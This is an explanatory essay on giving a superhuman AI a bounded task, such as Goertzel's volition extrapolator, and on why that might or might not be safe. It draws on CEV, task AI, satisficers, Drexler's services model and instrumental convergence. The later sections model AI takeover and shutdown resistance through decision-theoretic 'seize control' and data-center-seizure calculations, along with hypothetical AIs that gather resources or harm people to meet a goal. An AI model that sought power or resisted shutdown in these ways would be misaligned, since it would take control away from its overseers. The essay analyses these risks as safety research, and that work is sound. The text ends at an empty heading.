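# Giving a superhuman AI a bounded task: the volition extrapolator and the risk of other goals

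## What was proposed, and what is a volition extrapolator?

In August 2005 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building a superhuman AI, meaning one better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and giving it one short job. The AI would build a machine that works out what humanity would want if humanity were wiser, and people would then study the machine's output. Goertzel sent the idea to SL4, Eliezer Yudkowsky's mailing list about superhuman AI. The idea for such a machine came from Yudkowsky's theory of the year before. Goertzel's message is short and only half serious, but it is a clear early example of a recurring idea, that a very powerful AI might be safer with a small, definite task than with a standing mission to do good.

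Goertzel makes the suggestion in a few lines near the end of his message *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005). He imagines an AI "whose short-term goal is to make itself smart enough to build" the volition extrapolator, and then to apply it. He asks how anyone can know that the AI, once it is smarter than its makers, won't feel like doing something else. He doesn't really answer this, but he offers as mitigation that building the extrapolator is at least "a concrete and easy-to-specify goal" with a brief time horizon. A time horizon is how far ahead an agent cares about consequences, though Goertzel may have meant only that the job would soon be over.

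He wrote that he did not consider this a solution to the problem of Friendly AI (Yudkowsky's name for AI that is reliably good for people), and that he was posting it mainly for stimulation and amusement. He called the subject "highly science-fictional". He suspected that by the time anyone could build such a machine, humans would have ceded power to their own creations or realized that they never had it.

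Goertzel cautioned that making accurate volition extrapolators was "far more difficult than making superhuman AI's". If he was right, superhuman AI arrives first, and the natural way to get an extrapolator is to have the AI build it, which explains why he proposed this. The extrapolator could still be "easy to specify". Finding the prime factors of a thousand-digit number, for example, is very hard, but the task can be stated in one line. Goertzel's proposal depends on the extrapolator also being easy to specify, even if it is hard to build.

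### Volition and decision

The word "volition" has a special sense here that comes from Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His notice *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004) announced his theory in June 2004 under the title "Collective Volition", which is why Goertzel writes of a "Collective Volition Extrapolator". The theory became known as coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Goertzel's message uses "CEV" for both the theory and the machine, but CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal for what an AI should do, while a volition extrapolator is a device that computes an answer.

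*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it is there, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, since he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition.

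Knowing exactly what Fred's volition is doesn't determine how a helper should respond. Yudkowsky lists several options: advise Fred to change his mind, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond, or let him get it wrong so that he chooses more carefully next time. Similarly, a machine that computes volitions leaves open what anyone does with the result, and this is where Goertzel departs from Yudkowsky.

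Extrapolation is the step from the actual Fred to the Fred who knows about box B. People often take similar steps. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the theory on a reference site about AI alignment, gives an example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade because you can guess what the friend would say if they could see inside.

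Harder questions require more extrapolation. Yudkowsky next supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred's volition would be regarding the code of a Friendly AI. To answer for himself, Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. Different courses of study would make him a different person, who would probably write a different AI. Still, some of Fred's present wishes are relevant. He would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he has never seen a paperclip.

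As Yudkowsky describes it, a volition extrapolator would start from a model of a person's mind and estimate what the person would believe after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, or growing up for another fifty years. The actual computation would approximate this. He called the procedure a "dynamic" and acknowledged that in 2004 the word was a label for "something complicated". He pointed out that the label guarantees nothing, since someone could apply it to a program that replaced Fred with a potted plant and read his wishes from the waving leaves. He also thought it hopeless to write the procedure as an ordinary computer program, and believed it would have to be taught to a generally intelligent AI. He and Goertzel therefore roughly agreed that a very capable AI would have to come before any extrapolator.

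### What CEV was for

CEV extends the idea from Fred to all of humankind. The AI should extrapolate everyone's volitions and act only where they agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everybody would want not to be turned into paperclips, however long they reflected, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. This is the core of Yudkowsky's full definition, which has more clauses, including some about the people we wish we were.

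Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point, not a picture of the ideal world. He feared that programmers would write their own moral principles into an AI and that humanity would be stuck with the mistakes forever. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. CEV's purpose, in Yudkowsky's words, is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". The answer might be a different superintelligence, a legislative procedure or a constitution, and it need not be an AI.

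Yudkowsky wrote that CEV addresses only one part of Friendly AI, which is choosing something nice for the AI to do. He said Friendly AI also requires keeping a goal fixed while the system rewrites itself, and finding a way to give an AI any goal at all without accidentally wiping out the human species. He called avoiding accidental extinction the hard part. In his example, an AI trained to make humans smile may end up with a goal that could be satisfied by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Goertzel's version has the same limit, because "build a volition extrapolator" is itself a goal, and the AI has to keep that goal and interpret it as its makers intended.

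### From an AI that acts to a machine that reports

In Yudkowsky's design, the AI treats its own decision-making, including decisions about its own code, as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide. There is no separate extrapolator. In a June 2004 list message headed *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky rejected some readers' interpretation of collective volition as information that a Friendly AI would look up and then serve. His practical concern was that an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human wants could succeed by altering humans until their wants were easy to satisfy.

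Goertzel proposes that one AI build a separate machine to extrapolate volitions, and that people and AIs then study the result, possibly over several rounds. The first extrapolator would use only human volitions, and the AIs' role would be limited to helping study its answer. Goertzel liked having people study the results because living humans would then help decide their own future instead of leaving the decision to a computation. He would not accept an extrapolator's answer as good just because the machine produced it.

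Goertzel's later *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) shows where his reluctance came from. It adapts one of Yudkowsky's stories to be about Fred, who has decided to marry Susie. A superhuman AI examines Fred's mind and finds that Susie reminds him of his mother and that a more developed Fred would be disgusted by the match. It concludes that marrying her is not part of Fred's volition. Goertzel says he would be extremely wary of any being that did this to him and then imposed the result. He thinks part of being Fred is finding out about Susie for himself.

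Yudkowsky also worried about people's growth, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He guessed that a CEV that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would do harm because people would start consulting their extrapolated selves when they ought to be inventing their own philosophies. He thought people needed a CEV that would "shut up and help". Both worries have some merit. Goertzel's arrangement has one solid advantage because people can ignore a bad report but not a superhuman AI acting on one.

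That advantage applies only to the extrapolator, which may just sit in a room and print text. The AI that builds it is superhuman, and people can trust the printout only as far as that AI did what they asked. The proposal therefore moves much of the danger from the extrapolator to its builder. Goertzel's message also includes no plan to switch the builder off once its brief job is done. In his account, AIs are still around after the first extrapolator has run, studying its results alongside people. Eleven weeks later, in a November 2005 list message headed *Re: Extrapolated volition*, Michael Wilson set out five basic approaches to the goals of a Friendly AI. One was to have the AI do something specific and then shut down, which he noted means putting a strong bound on how long it will be around.

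### Utility, expected utility and instrumental goals

Arguments about what such an AI would do mostly use terms from decision theory. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. It doesn't have to represent pleasure or self-interest. For example, an agent could assign a utility of 1 to outcomes where a working extrapolator exists and 0 to all others.

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability given that action:

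EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without the umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Anyone writing down a goal therefore has to consider the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Humans are not like this, as Yudkowsky told the list in 2004, and an AI need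 not be either, but much of the theory takes the maximizer as its model.

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps to reach another goal. In Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), someone wants to give their sick sister penicillin only because it raises her chance of living from 0.3 to 0.9. If they learned that it would kill her, they would fight to keep it away from her. Instrumental goals change with an agent's beliefs, but some are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent with any of a wide range of final goals will have reason to stay in existence and to keep those goals from changing.

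Goertzel's proposal gives the AI an instrumental goal, which is to make itself smart enough to build the extrapolator. The self-improvement is only a means to that end, but it is also the step that makes the AI smarter than its makers, so the first stage of the task is what Goertzel worries about.

### Four questions in one

Goertzel's single sentence of reassurance runs together several claims that could be true or false separately.

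Building a volition extrapolator may not be a bounded task, meaning one whose goal an AI could fully meet within a limited region, time and amount of effort. Although the task is to build one machine, Goertzel expected the first extrapolator to involve a lot of approximations, and there is no obvious point at which building a better one would stop being worth the effort.

Naming a volition extrapolator takes only a sentence, but the name doesn't specify the machine well enough for an AI to build it. In 2010, Goertzel remarked in the comments under his essay that nobody had yet formalized CEV.

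People could not check the volition extrapolator's output against a known answer, because nobody has independent knowledge of what a wiser humanity wants. By contrast, anyone can check a proposed set of prime factors by multiplying them together.

Goertzel's worry covers at least two kinds of failure. The AI might lose the goal while rewriting itself, or it might keep the goal and do things nobody wanted as a means to it. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) wrote that the behavior of AI goals under repeated self-modification was "basically unknown", and guessed that abstract principles would survive it better than specific rules such as a ban on killing humans. Yet eighteen months later he recommended the goal of building an extrapolator because it was concrete. A concrete goal may be enough if it only has to last until the extrapolator works, but an AI that is making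 itself smarter could rewrite itself many times in a short while. Bostrom's argument suggests that the goal would survive, since an agent that wants to build an extrapolator has a reason to preserve that goal. In 2010 Goertzel still regarded the stability of goals as the main open question about beneficial AI.

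## What makes a task bounded, and why might that be safer?

Goertzel's AI would do one job that people give it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of AI a genie. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts powerful AIs by how they relate to their users. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts in the world on its own judgment, pursuing goals that may be far in the future.

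In these terms, the AI in Yudkowsky's CEV would be a sovereign. Goertzel's volition extrapolator is close to an oracle, since it only reports, and the AI that builds it is a genie. A sovereign does not have to be very powerful. *Superintelligence 15* points out that an AI that did ordinary office work on its own initiative would be one.

Bostrom thinks it is less obvious than it seems that oracles are the safest type of AI and sovereigns the most dangerous. A genie does seem riskier than an oracle because it needs access to the world. If its owners plan to confine it tightly, they might as well ask for blueprints instead. But an oracle or a genie may also be controlled by one person, who could misuse it. Bostrom adds that the difference between a genie and a sovereign is small, and that each of the three types could more or less do the work of the others. Any extra safety therefore has to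 come from limits on the commands, not from calling the AI a genie.

### Filling a cauldron

In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, Yudkowsky defines a task as a goal that an AI can achieve completely within a limited region and a fixed time, using a limited amount of effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because it covers paperclips everywhere and at all times, and more effort always yields more of them. The definition limits the goal's scope, but the AI may still work without supervision. One commenter on the page found the term "task AI" confusing because it makes people imagine an AI with no autonomy.

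The limit on effort is the hardest to secure. Arbital shows why with Disney's sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose that Mickey is more careful and gives the broom a deadline. The broom is an expected utility maximizer with this utility function:

U(o) = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm, and 0 otherwise

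This task looks bounded in every way. It concerns one cauldron and ends at a fixed time, and a few buckets should be enough for the top score of 1. Filling a second cauldron would not raise the broom's score.

However, the broom has to choose between plans without knowing for certain how they will turn out. Since the utility is always 1 or 0, the expected utility of a plan is just its probability of success:

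EU(plan) = P(full | plan) × 1 + P(not full | plan) × 0 = P(full | plan)

Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron, its camera shows water near the brim, and it puts the probability of success at 0.99. The remaining 0.01 covers cases like a broken camera or a corrupted memory. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, adds the chance that the cauldron leaks. Pouring another bucket guards against some of these cases and raises the probability to, say, 0.999, and pouring more raises it to 0.9999.

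The gains shrink quickly, from 0.009 to 0.0009, but they never reach zero. The utility function doesn't include effort, so a maximizer picks a plan that scores 0.9999 over one that scores 0.999, however much more effort it takes. It would stop at a probability of exactly 1, but a careful reasoner never assigns that to a matter of fact, since no later evidence could then change its mind (a principle called Cromwell's rule). Although the utility function has a maximum, no plan is certain to reach it, so for every plan there is a slightly better one that takes more effort, up to the most the broom can exert.

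Penalizing the broom for using water would limit how much it pours, but not what else it does to make a full cauldron more likely. If each bucket subtracted 0.002 from its utility, the broom would pour the bucket that gains 0.009 and skip the one that gains 0.0009. But it would still take actions that don't use a bucket, such as barring the door so that nobody could tip the cauldron over. To prevent this, Mickey would have to assign a value to everything he cares about. MIRI illustrates this with a mock list of what the broom's utility function left out, including −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 if someone dies.

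### Stopping at good enough

A different repair changes how the broom chooses. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. Here is how a maximizer and a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 would treat three plans:

| Plan | Expected utility | Maximizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the cauldron and stop | 0.99 | Ranks it last | Accepts |
| Fill it and add another bucket | 0.999 | Ranks it second | Accepts |
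| Pour until the workshop floods | 0.9999 | Ranks it first | Accepts |

The satisficer can fill the cauldron and stop, because 0.99 is already above the threshold. Arbital concludes that this rule seems to define a task. Both brooms have the same utility function but use different rules for choosing.

The flood also passes the satisficer's test. The threshold sets a minimum for confidence but doesn't limit effort or damage, so it even allows a plan that fills the cauldron by 1pm and destroys the world afterwards. The satisficer's behavior therefore depends on how it searches for plans. If it tries simple plans first, it will probably fill the cauldron and stop. But Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that at many steps in an AI's thinking, taking the highest-ranking option is just as easy as taking a random good one. Limiting effort and side effects directly is a separate problem.

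A satisficer might also turn itself into a maximizer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this is a very easy way for an AI that can rewrite itself to meet its threshold. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer only sometimes does, so expected utility is at least as high with a maximizer in charge. If the satisficer has found a complicated plan that meets the threshold, then becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer carry out the plan also meets it, and may be simpler.

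A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which the satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally, who needs an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expectation before the toss is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, which raises her expectation to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

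Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, like the broom once the cauldron looks full. The reply was that it has no reason to stay the same either, because both choices meet the threshold. Armstrong's title is therefore too strong for ordinary cases, because a satisficer generally has no reason to become a maximizer, although nothing in its rule prevents it. One reader thought a satisficer was more likely to build a maximizing helper, which would keep going after the satisficer had finished. Goertzel's builder could do this by handing the hard parts of the extrapolator to a second AI.

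### Every part has to stop

An AI with a bounded top-level goal can still contain parts whose goals are unbounded. Suppose one routine inside the broom manages its memory and aims to use it as efficiently as possible. There may always be a little more memory to save, so the routine has reason to keep working after the cauldron is full, and a clever enough routine might look for resources outside the broom. MIRI concludes that if designers can't tell whether any subprocess behaves like this, the safety of the top-level goal may not matter.

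This also applies to oracles, AIs that only answer questions. In an old reply reprinted in *Superintelligence 15*, Yudkowsky argued that an oracle still needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to learn, choose answers and perhaps improve its own code, and any of these activities could be open-ended.

Self-improvement is the worrying part of Goertzel's proposal. The AI is supposed to make itself "smart enough" to build the extrapolator, but Goertzel doesn't say how it would know that it had reached that threshold. A maximizer would always have a reason to keep improving itself, since more intelligence would make success slightly more likely. Building the extrapolator has the same problem, because the AI could always run one more check on the finished machine.

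Goertzel offers a stopping rule for a later stage. He imagines a series of extrapolators, each working from humanity as it is after studying the previous machine's results. Once successive machines "substantially agree for a few iterations", he would put some trust in the answer. This is a sensible threshold for when people should stop building extrapolators, but it doesn't limit what the superhuman AI does to produce the first one.

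AI companies today also try to bound every part of a job. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, requires an AI agent and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers which subgoals the agent may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, and if the agent passes work to other agents, it must keep them within the same scope.

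These instructions are in ordinary language, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. The instructions do address the weak points of the cauldron example, since they limit effort directly and extend the limits to helpers. They also show how unusual Goertzel's task is. His AI would need explicit authorization before it could start, because OpenAI lists self-modification among the high-risk activities that an agent must otherwise avoid.

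### What a task AI gains and what it costs

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons why a task AI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. Some of these reasons apply to Goertzel's proposal more than others do.

A task AI can ask its users questions before and during the job, but this helps only if it recognizes that something is unclear. A genie might also describe its plan in advance, but it would have to summarize a large and complicated future in a short conversation. According to *Superintelligence 15*, such a preview is most useful when the AI is unsure whether some feature of the outcome would bother people. If the AI is wrong about their values and doesn't know it, it won't think to mention the feature that matters.

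A task AI also needs only enough power for its task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. If the task is modest, this could be the largest of the four advantages. Goertzel's proposal benefits little from it, because he believed that an accurate extrapolator is far harder to make than a superhuman AI. The AI that builds the extrapolator would have to be extremely capable, and its makers couldn't easily predict how capable.

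Another advantage is that a bounded task ends. Once the AI has finished the job, further effort doesn't improve it. An extrapolator could have this property if its makers wrote down what counts as finished and used something better than a maximizer to build it.

Finally, people have less to specify with a bounded task. To get a cure for cancer, they would have to explain what counts as a cure and which side effects to avoid, such as killing the patients. That is difficult, but probably easier than describing everything of value. The extrapolator is an awkward case because it is a single machine whose job is to work out what people value.

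According to Arbital, choosing a task AI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In his 2017 talk, Soares also recommended starting with limited tasks, but said that even with an arbitrarily large computer, he couldn't build a smarter-than-human AI that would put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects.

The main drawback of a task AI is that its owners may be tempted to misuse it. They can do so for as long as it runs, because it will carry out their next order too, whereas people who build a sovereign could misuse their position mostly during development, before it starts acting on its own. Goertzel's builder could still do other jobs after finishing the extrapolator, and its owners could use it to seize power instead of studying the extrapolator's output. CEV was partly an attempt to avoid this kind of temptation.

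### Real orders or predicted ones

A genie that takes orders from people is safer than one that guesses its orders only if guessing is dangerous. Around the end of 2015, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated this with Yudkowsky in comments on Arbital. Christiano favored "act-based agents", which take the actions they predict their users would choose or approve. According to a related Arbital comment, such an AI would treat an order to paint all the cars pink as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of.

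To make the comparison exact, Christiano described a "pseudo-genie" based on a genie that is safe when people supervise it. When the original genie would consult a human, the pseudo-genie usually predicts the human's answer and acts on that prediction, and only occasionally asks. Christiano's "weak claim" was that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed anyway. His "strong claim" was that, if the human behaves sensibly, the prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong to cause such a failure.

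Christiano didn't expect errors that bad to be common. An AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user won't order something that kills the user. Most mistakes would lead it to do things that people didn't quite want but could correct later. Requiring real orders, however, means that a genie needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision. That person may need advice from other AIs, which need people to make their decisions, and so on. Christiano concluded that insisting on real orders provided "relatively little safety at a great cost".

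Yudkowsky thought that predicting people well enough was much harder than Christiano assumed. He gave the example of asking a cautious genie for a burrito. The genie should make the burrito, avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large effects it expects, but it doesn't have to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He also worried that an AI could predict approval correctly and still kill people. If it searches hard for proposals its user would accept, it may find one the user would accept by mistake.

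In one of his replies, Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim only "so long as nothing goes wrong". For instance, if the AI simulates a person's answers to 99 questions and then consults them on question 100, they haven't seen the first 99 and may answer differently than if they had. He also pointed out that small errors can add up. Suppose that in each round of orders there is a 1% chance that the user would notice a serious problem and object. In any single round, the best guess is that the user says nothing. But over 100 independent rounds, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An AI that always guessed the most likely answer would never predict an objection, even though each guess was reasonable. An AI that simulated objections at the correct rate would avoid this failure, but it would need to know the rate.

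By the end, the two had moved closer on the weak claim. Yudkowsky thought they mainly differed on how well the AIs people ought to build could predict human behavior. Christiano said the point mattered to him because it gave a fairly clear research path from a safe genie to one that needs little human involvement.

Both have a point, depending on the decision. Requiring real orders seems worth the trouble when a mistake would be irreversible, as many mistakes by a first superhuman AI might be, but it would be a nuisance for small choices. OpenAI splits the work roughly this way. In the London example, the assistant guesses that the traveler prefers non-stop flights, but it lists this guess in its plan and asks for approval before booking anything.

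Christiano's pseudo-genie also resembles the volition extrapolator, but its task is more modest. It predicts what its actual user would say today, so its makers can test it by asking the user. An extrapolator's answer can't be tested this way because the wiser humanity it describes doesn't exist.

### What the first task should be

Yudkowsky came to agree with Goertzel that the first superhuman AI should have a limited job, but they disagree about what that job should be. Arbital recommends that the first AI be a task AI that performs a "relatively simple pivotal act", meaning something big enough to get humanity out of immediate danger. The people involved would agree in advance to try CEV next, using a second AI. Goertzel would instead make the extrapolator the first task.

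One of Arbital's reasons for delaying CEV doesn't apply to Goertzel's proposal. A CEV agent would have an open-ended mission to act in the world, whereas Goertzel's AI only has to build a machine that reports. But Arbital also objects that CEV is a strange goal that involves recursion, and that phrases like "know more" are complicated and depend on values. Goertzel's AI would face those difficulties too. His proposal turns the content of CEV into a task, which narrows the AI's mission but doesn't make the idea of extrapolation any simpler.

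The order also matters because the AI's makers are more likely to notice that it misunderstood its first job if that job is simple. An AI that misunderstood "extrapolate humanity's volition" might produce a machine that works smoothly and gives the wrong answer. But unlike a machine that prints a report, a pivotal act requires an AI to do something drastic in the world. Goertzel's choice might therefore be safer if people could somehow confine the builder to designing the machine, but he doesn't propose this.

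### Many services instead of one agent

All of these proposals assume a single powerful AI that receives a goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI need not take that form. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks. Together they could do anything a general superhuman AI could do, including developing new services.

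Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces another text and is finished. It might translate better if it knew a great deal about psychology, history and engineering, perhaps more than any human. But Drexler argues that if its developers optimize it for both quality and efficiency, it will use its computation only for the translation. Knowing a lot about the world doesn't by itself lead an AI to make plans for it.

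This avoids the cauldron problem by rejecting the assumption that the system, like the broom, compares possible futures and acts to bring about the one it prefers. A translation system only has to produce a good text, and we don't need to model it as an agent with preferences about the future. In Drexler's view, instrumental goals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources mostly come from final goals of indefinite scope, and a very intelligent system with a bounded task need not have them.

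Drexler also separates building AI from using it. One set of services would develop systems, and the finished products would be stable, so people could test them thoroughly before use. Applying this to Goertzel's proposal would remove the instruction to "make itself smart enough". People would instead use development services to produce a better system, test it and then give it part of the extrapolator to build. Some parts might resemble Drexler's proposed models of human approval, which would learn from news, fiction, law and philosophy how people react to different actions. These models would predict people's opinions without acting on them.

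It is less clear that people will be content with such services. Drexler thought there would be remarkably little incentive to build risky self-transforming agents, because services could supply the same value. But he also expected people to want AIs that plan and act in the world, and he was right. The assistant in OpenAI's document is a general system that books trips and coordinates software projects. Drexler would have preferred to bound the system itself, but OpenAI tries to bound each job the assistant does.

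Drexler writes that services could make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent, and could give more power to people who want to do harm. A collection of bounded services might also start to behave like an agent even though no single service is one. He leaves the conditions for preventing this to further study.

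## Does a short deadline remove the reason to seek power?

Goertzel also found it reassuring that building the extrapolator has a brief time horizon. He didn't explain why this would help, but there is a good argument for it. People fear that a superhuman AI would gather resources and resist shutdown whatever job they gave it. Gaining this kind of power usually takes time and resources at first and helps only later, so an AI that cares only about the next few days may have no use for it.

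### Why most goals make power useful

Bostrom's point that almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to stay in existence is part of a broader thesis, instrumental convergence, which also covers gathering resources. An AI that wants only to build a volition extrapolator would have a reason to seek more computers and control over anyone who might interrupt it or switch it off, even if it didn't dislike people or enjoy power. The same is true of an AI that wants to cure a disease or make paperclips.

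Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used decision theory to examine this argument. He imagined an agent with randomly generated final goals and asked whether power, roughly the ability to achieve whatever one wants, would usually be worth pursuing. He found at least some truth in the claim, but an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing its goals. For instance, a laboratory and a data center provide different abilities, and which is worth more depends on those goals. The argument predicts behavior better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, as a superhuman AI might, because such power would serve almost any goal.

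The philosopher David Thorstad is more skeptical. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he points out that power can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, and that an agent can pursue some power without disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI that cared only about the extrapolator would have no such scruples, so how far it would go to get power depends a lot on what else its makers get it to care about.

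Goertzel had a similar doubt. In the 2012 *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute argued that a powerful machine with the final goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, would solve it "by whatever means necessary". Goertzel replied that Muehlhauser was assuming a much stronger sense of "convergent" than Bostrom's.

### The deadline calculation

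A short horizon could keep even an AI without scruples from seeking power. Suppose that an AI could take over a neighboring data center. This would cost it 100 units of work up front, and the extra computers would then let it do 2 more units a day. If the AI cares about the next T days, its net gain is:

net gain = 2 × T − 100

Over 1,000 days the AI gains a net 1,900 units, but over 5 days it loses 90. It breaks even after 100 / 2 = 50 days, so with any shorter horizon it does better to leave the data center alone.

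In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists an "adequate temporal horizon" among the conditions for an AI to attempt a takeover. He means that the AI has to care about a period long enough for it to take over and then use its power. If its job is to fetch coffee within five minutes, taking over the world doesn't help if it can't do so in that time.

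Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, adds the risk of shutdown. His AI earns one unit of reward per time step. It has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which means that it values each step's reward γ times as much as the previous step's. People shut it down with probability p at each step. Alternatively, it can spend one step seizing control, at an extra cost C, and then collect its reward forever. The two options are worth:

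cooperate = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

seize control = γ / (1 − γ) − C

A patient AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step values cooperation at 50.25. Seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost, so the AI does it if the cost is below 48.75. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, that threshold falls to about 3.7. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, cooperation is worth 1.33 and control only 1, so the AI wouldn't seize control even at zero cost. Saklakov notes that such a short-sighted AI might be bad at long-term tasks. He also assumes a takeover always succeeds, which exaggerates its appeal.

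Patience matters in a different way in a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021, which Thorstad discusses at length. They showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states of the world, an optimal agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states, where it can move freely between them or stay in one. If we assign the rewards at random, a very patient agent enters the room whenever any of the three states has a higher reward than shutdown, which happens three times in four. An agent that cares only about the next step compares shutdown with just the first state in the room, so it enters half the time.

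Thorstad objects that this result depends on how we count states. If we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave, the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose Dreamland. If that seems silly because a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, then the original count is also weak evidence about real agents. The theorem also concerns rewards assigned at random, and developers don't choose rewards at random.

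Even a short-sighted agent might want some power. Turner (2022) suggests in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that more short-sighted agents may gather power that is useful soon, while patient ones gather power that is useful in the long run.

### Why the safe horizon shrinks

How much protection a five-day horizon gives depends on what the AI can do in five days. Suppose that a more capable AI can take over the data center for a tenth of the cost and get ten times as much out of it:

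| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost up front | 100 | 10 |
| Gain per day | 2 | 20 |
| Break-even point | 50 days | half a day |
| Net gain over 5 days | −90 | +90 |
| Net gain over 1,000 days | +1,900 | +19,990 |

The same five-day horizon now gives the AI a reason to seize the data center. Its makers would have to shorten the horizon to less than half a day, and shorten it again whenever the AI improved. They would also have to know how capable it was. This is particularly difficult with Goertzel's AI, because its first step is to make itself smarter.

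Saklakov's formulas give a similar result. Take an AI that values each day half as much as the day before and faces a 50% chance of shutdown per day. If seizing control takes a day, the AI won't do it even if it has to give up no reward. If seizing control takes only an hour, each step in the model becomes an hour, with an equivalent discount factor of about 0.97 and a 3% chance of shutdown. The AI would then give up as much as about 16 hours' worth of reward to take control, although it is no more patient than before.

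Goertzel expected an accurate extrapolator to be hard to build, so the job may not be short. If the work takes three years, an AI that plans the whole project has to care about what happens three years from now, which is longer than the 1,000 days in the example. An AI that wants a working extrapolator to exist, with no deadline, has no limit on how far into the future it cares about.

A deadline for the job doesn't limit how much power the AI wants in the meantime. Suppose that designing the extrapolator would take 1,000 days on the AI's own computers and its makers want it in 5. The AI then needs 200 times as much computing power, and needs it immediately. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system has the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It gives tumors to every living person, because that is the fastest way to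 test its drugs. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which rejected the plan on moral grounds. This suggests that an AI can understand an instruction better than Russell's story assumes, but it's weak evidence about what a superhuman AI would do.

If an AI can gain power with almost no effort, even a tiny benefit before the deadline is reason enough to seek it. A short deadline leaves a maximizer like the cauldron-filling broom less time for extra precautions, but a fast enough AI could still take them.

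### A horizon that ends when the door opens

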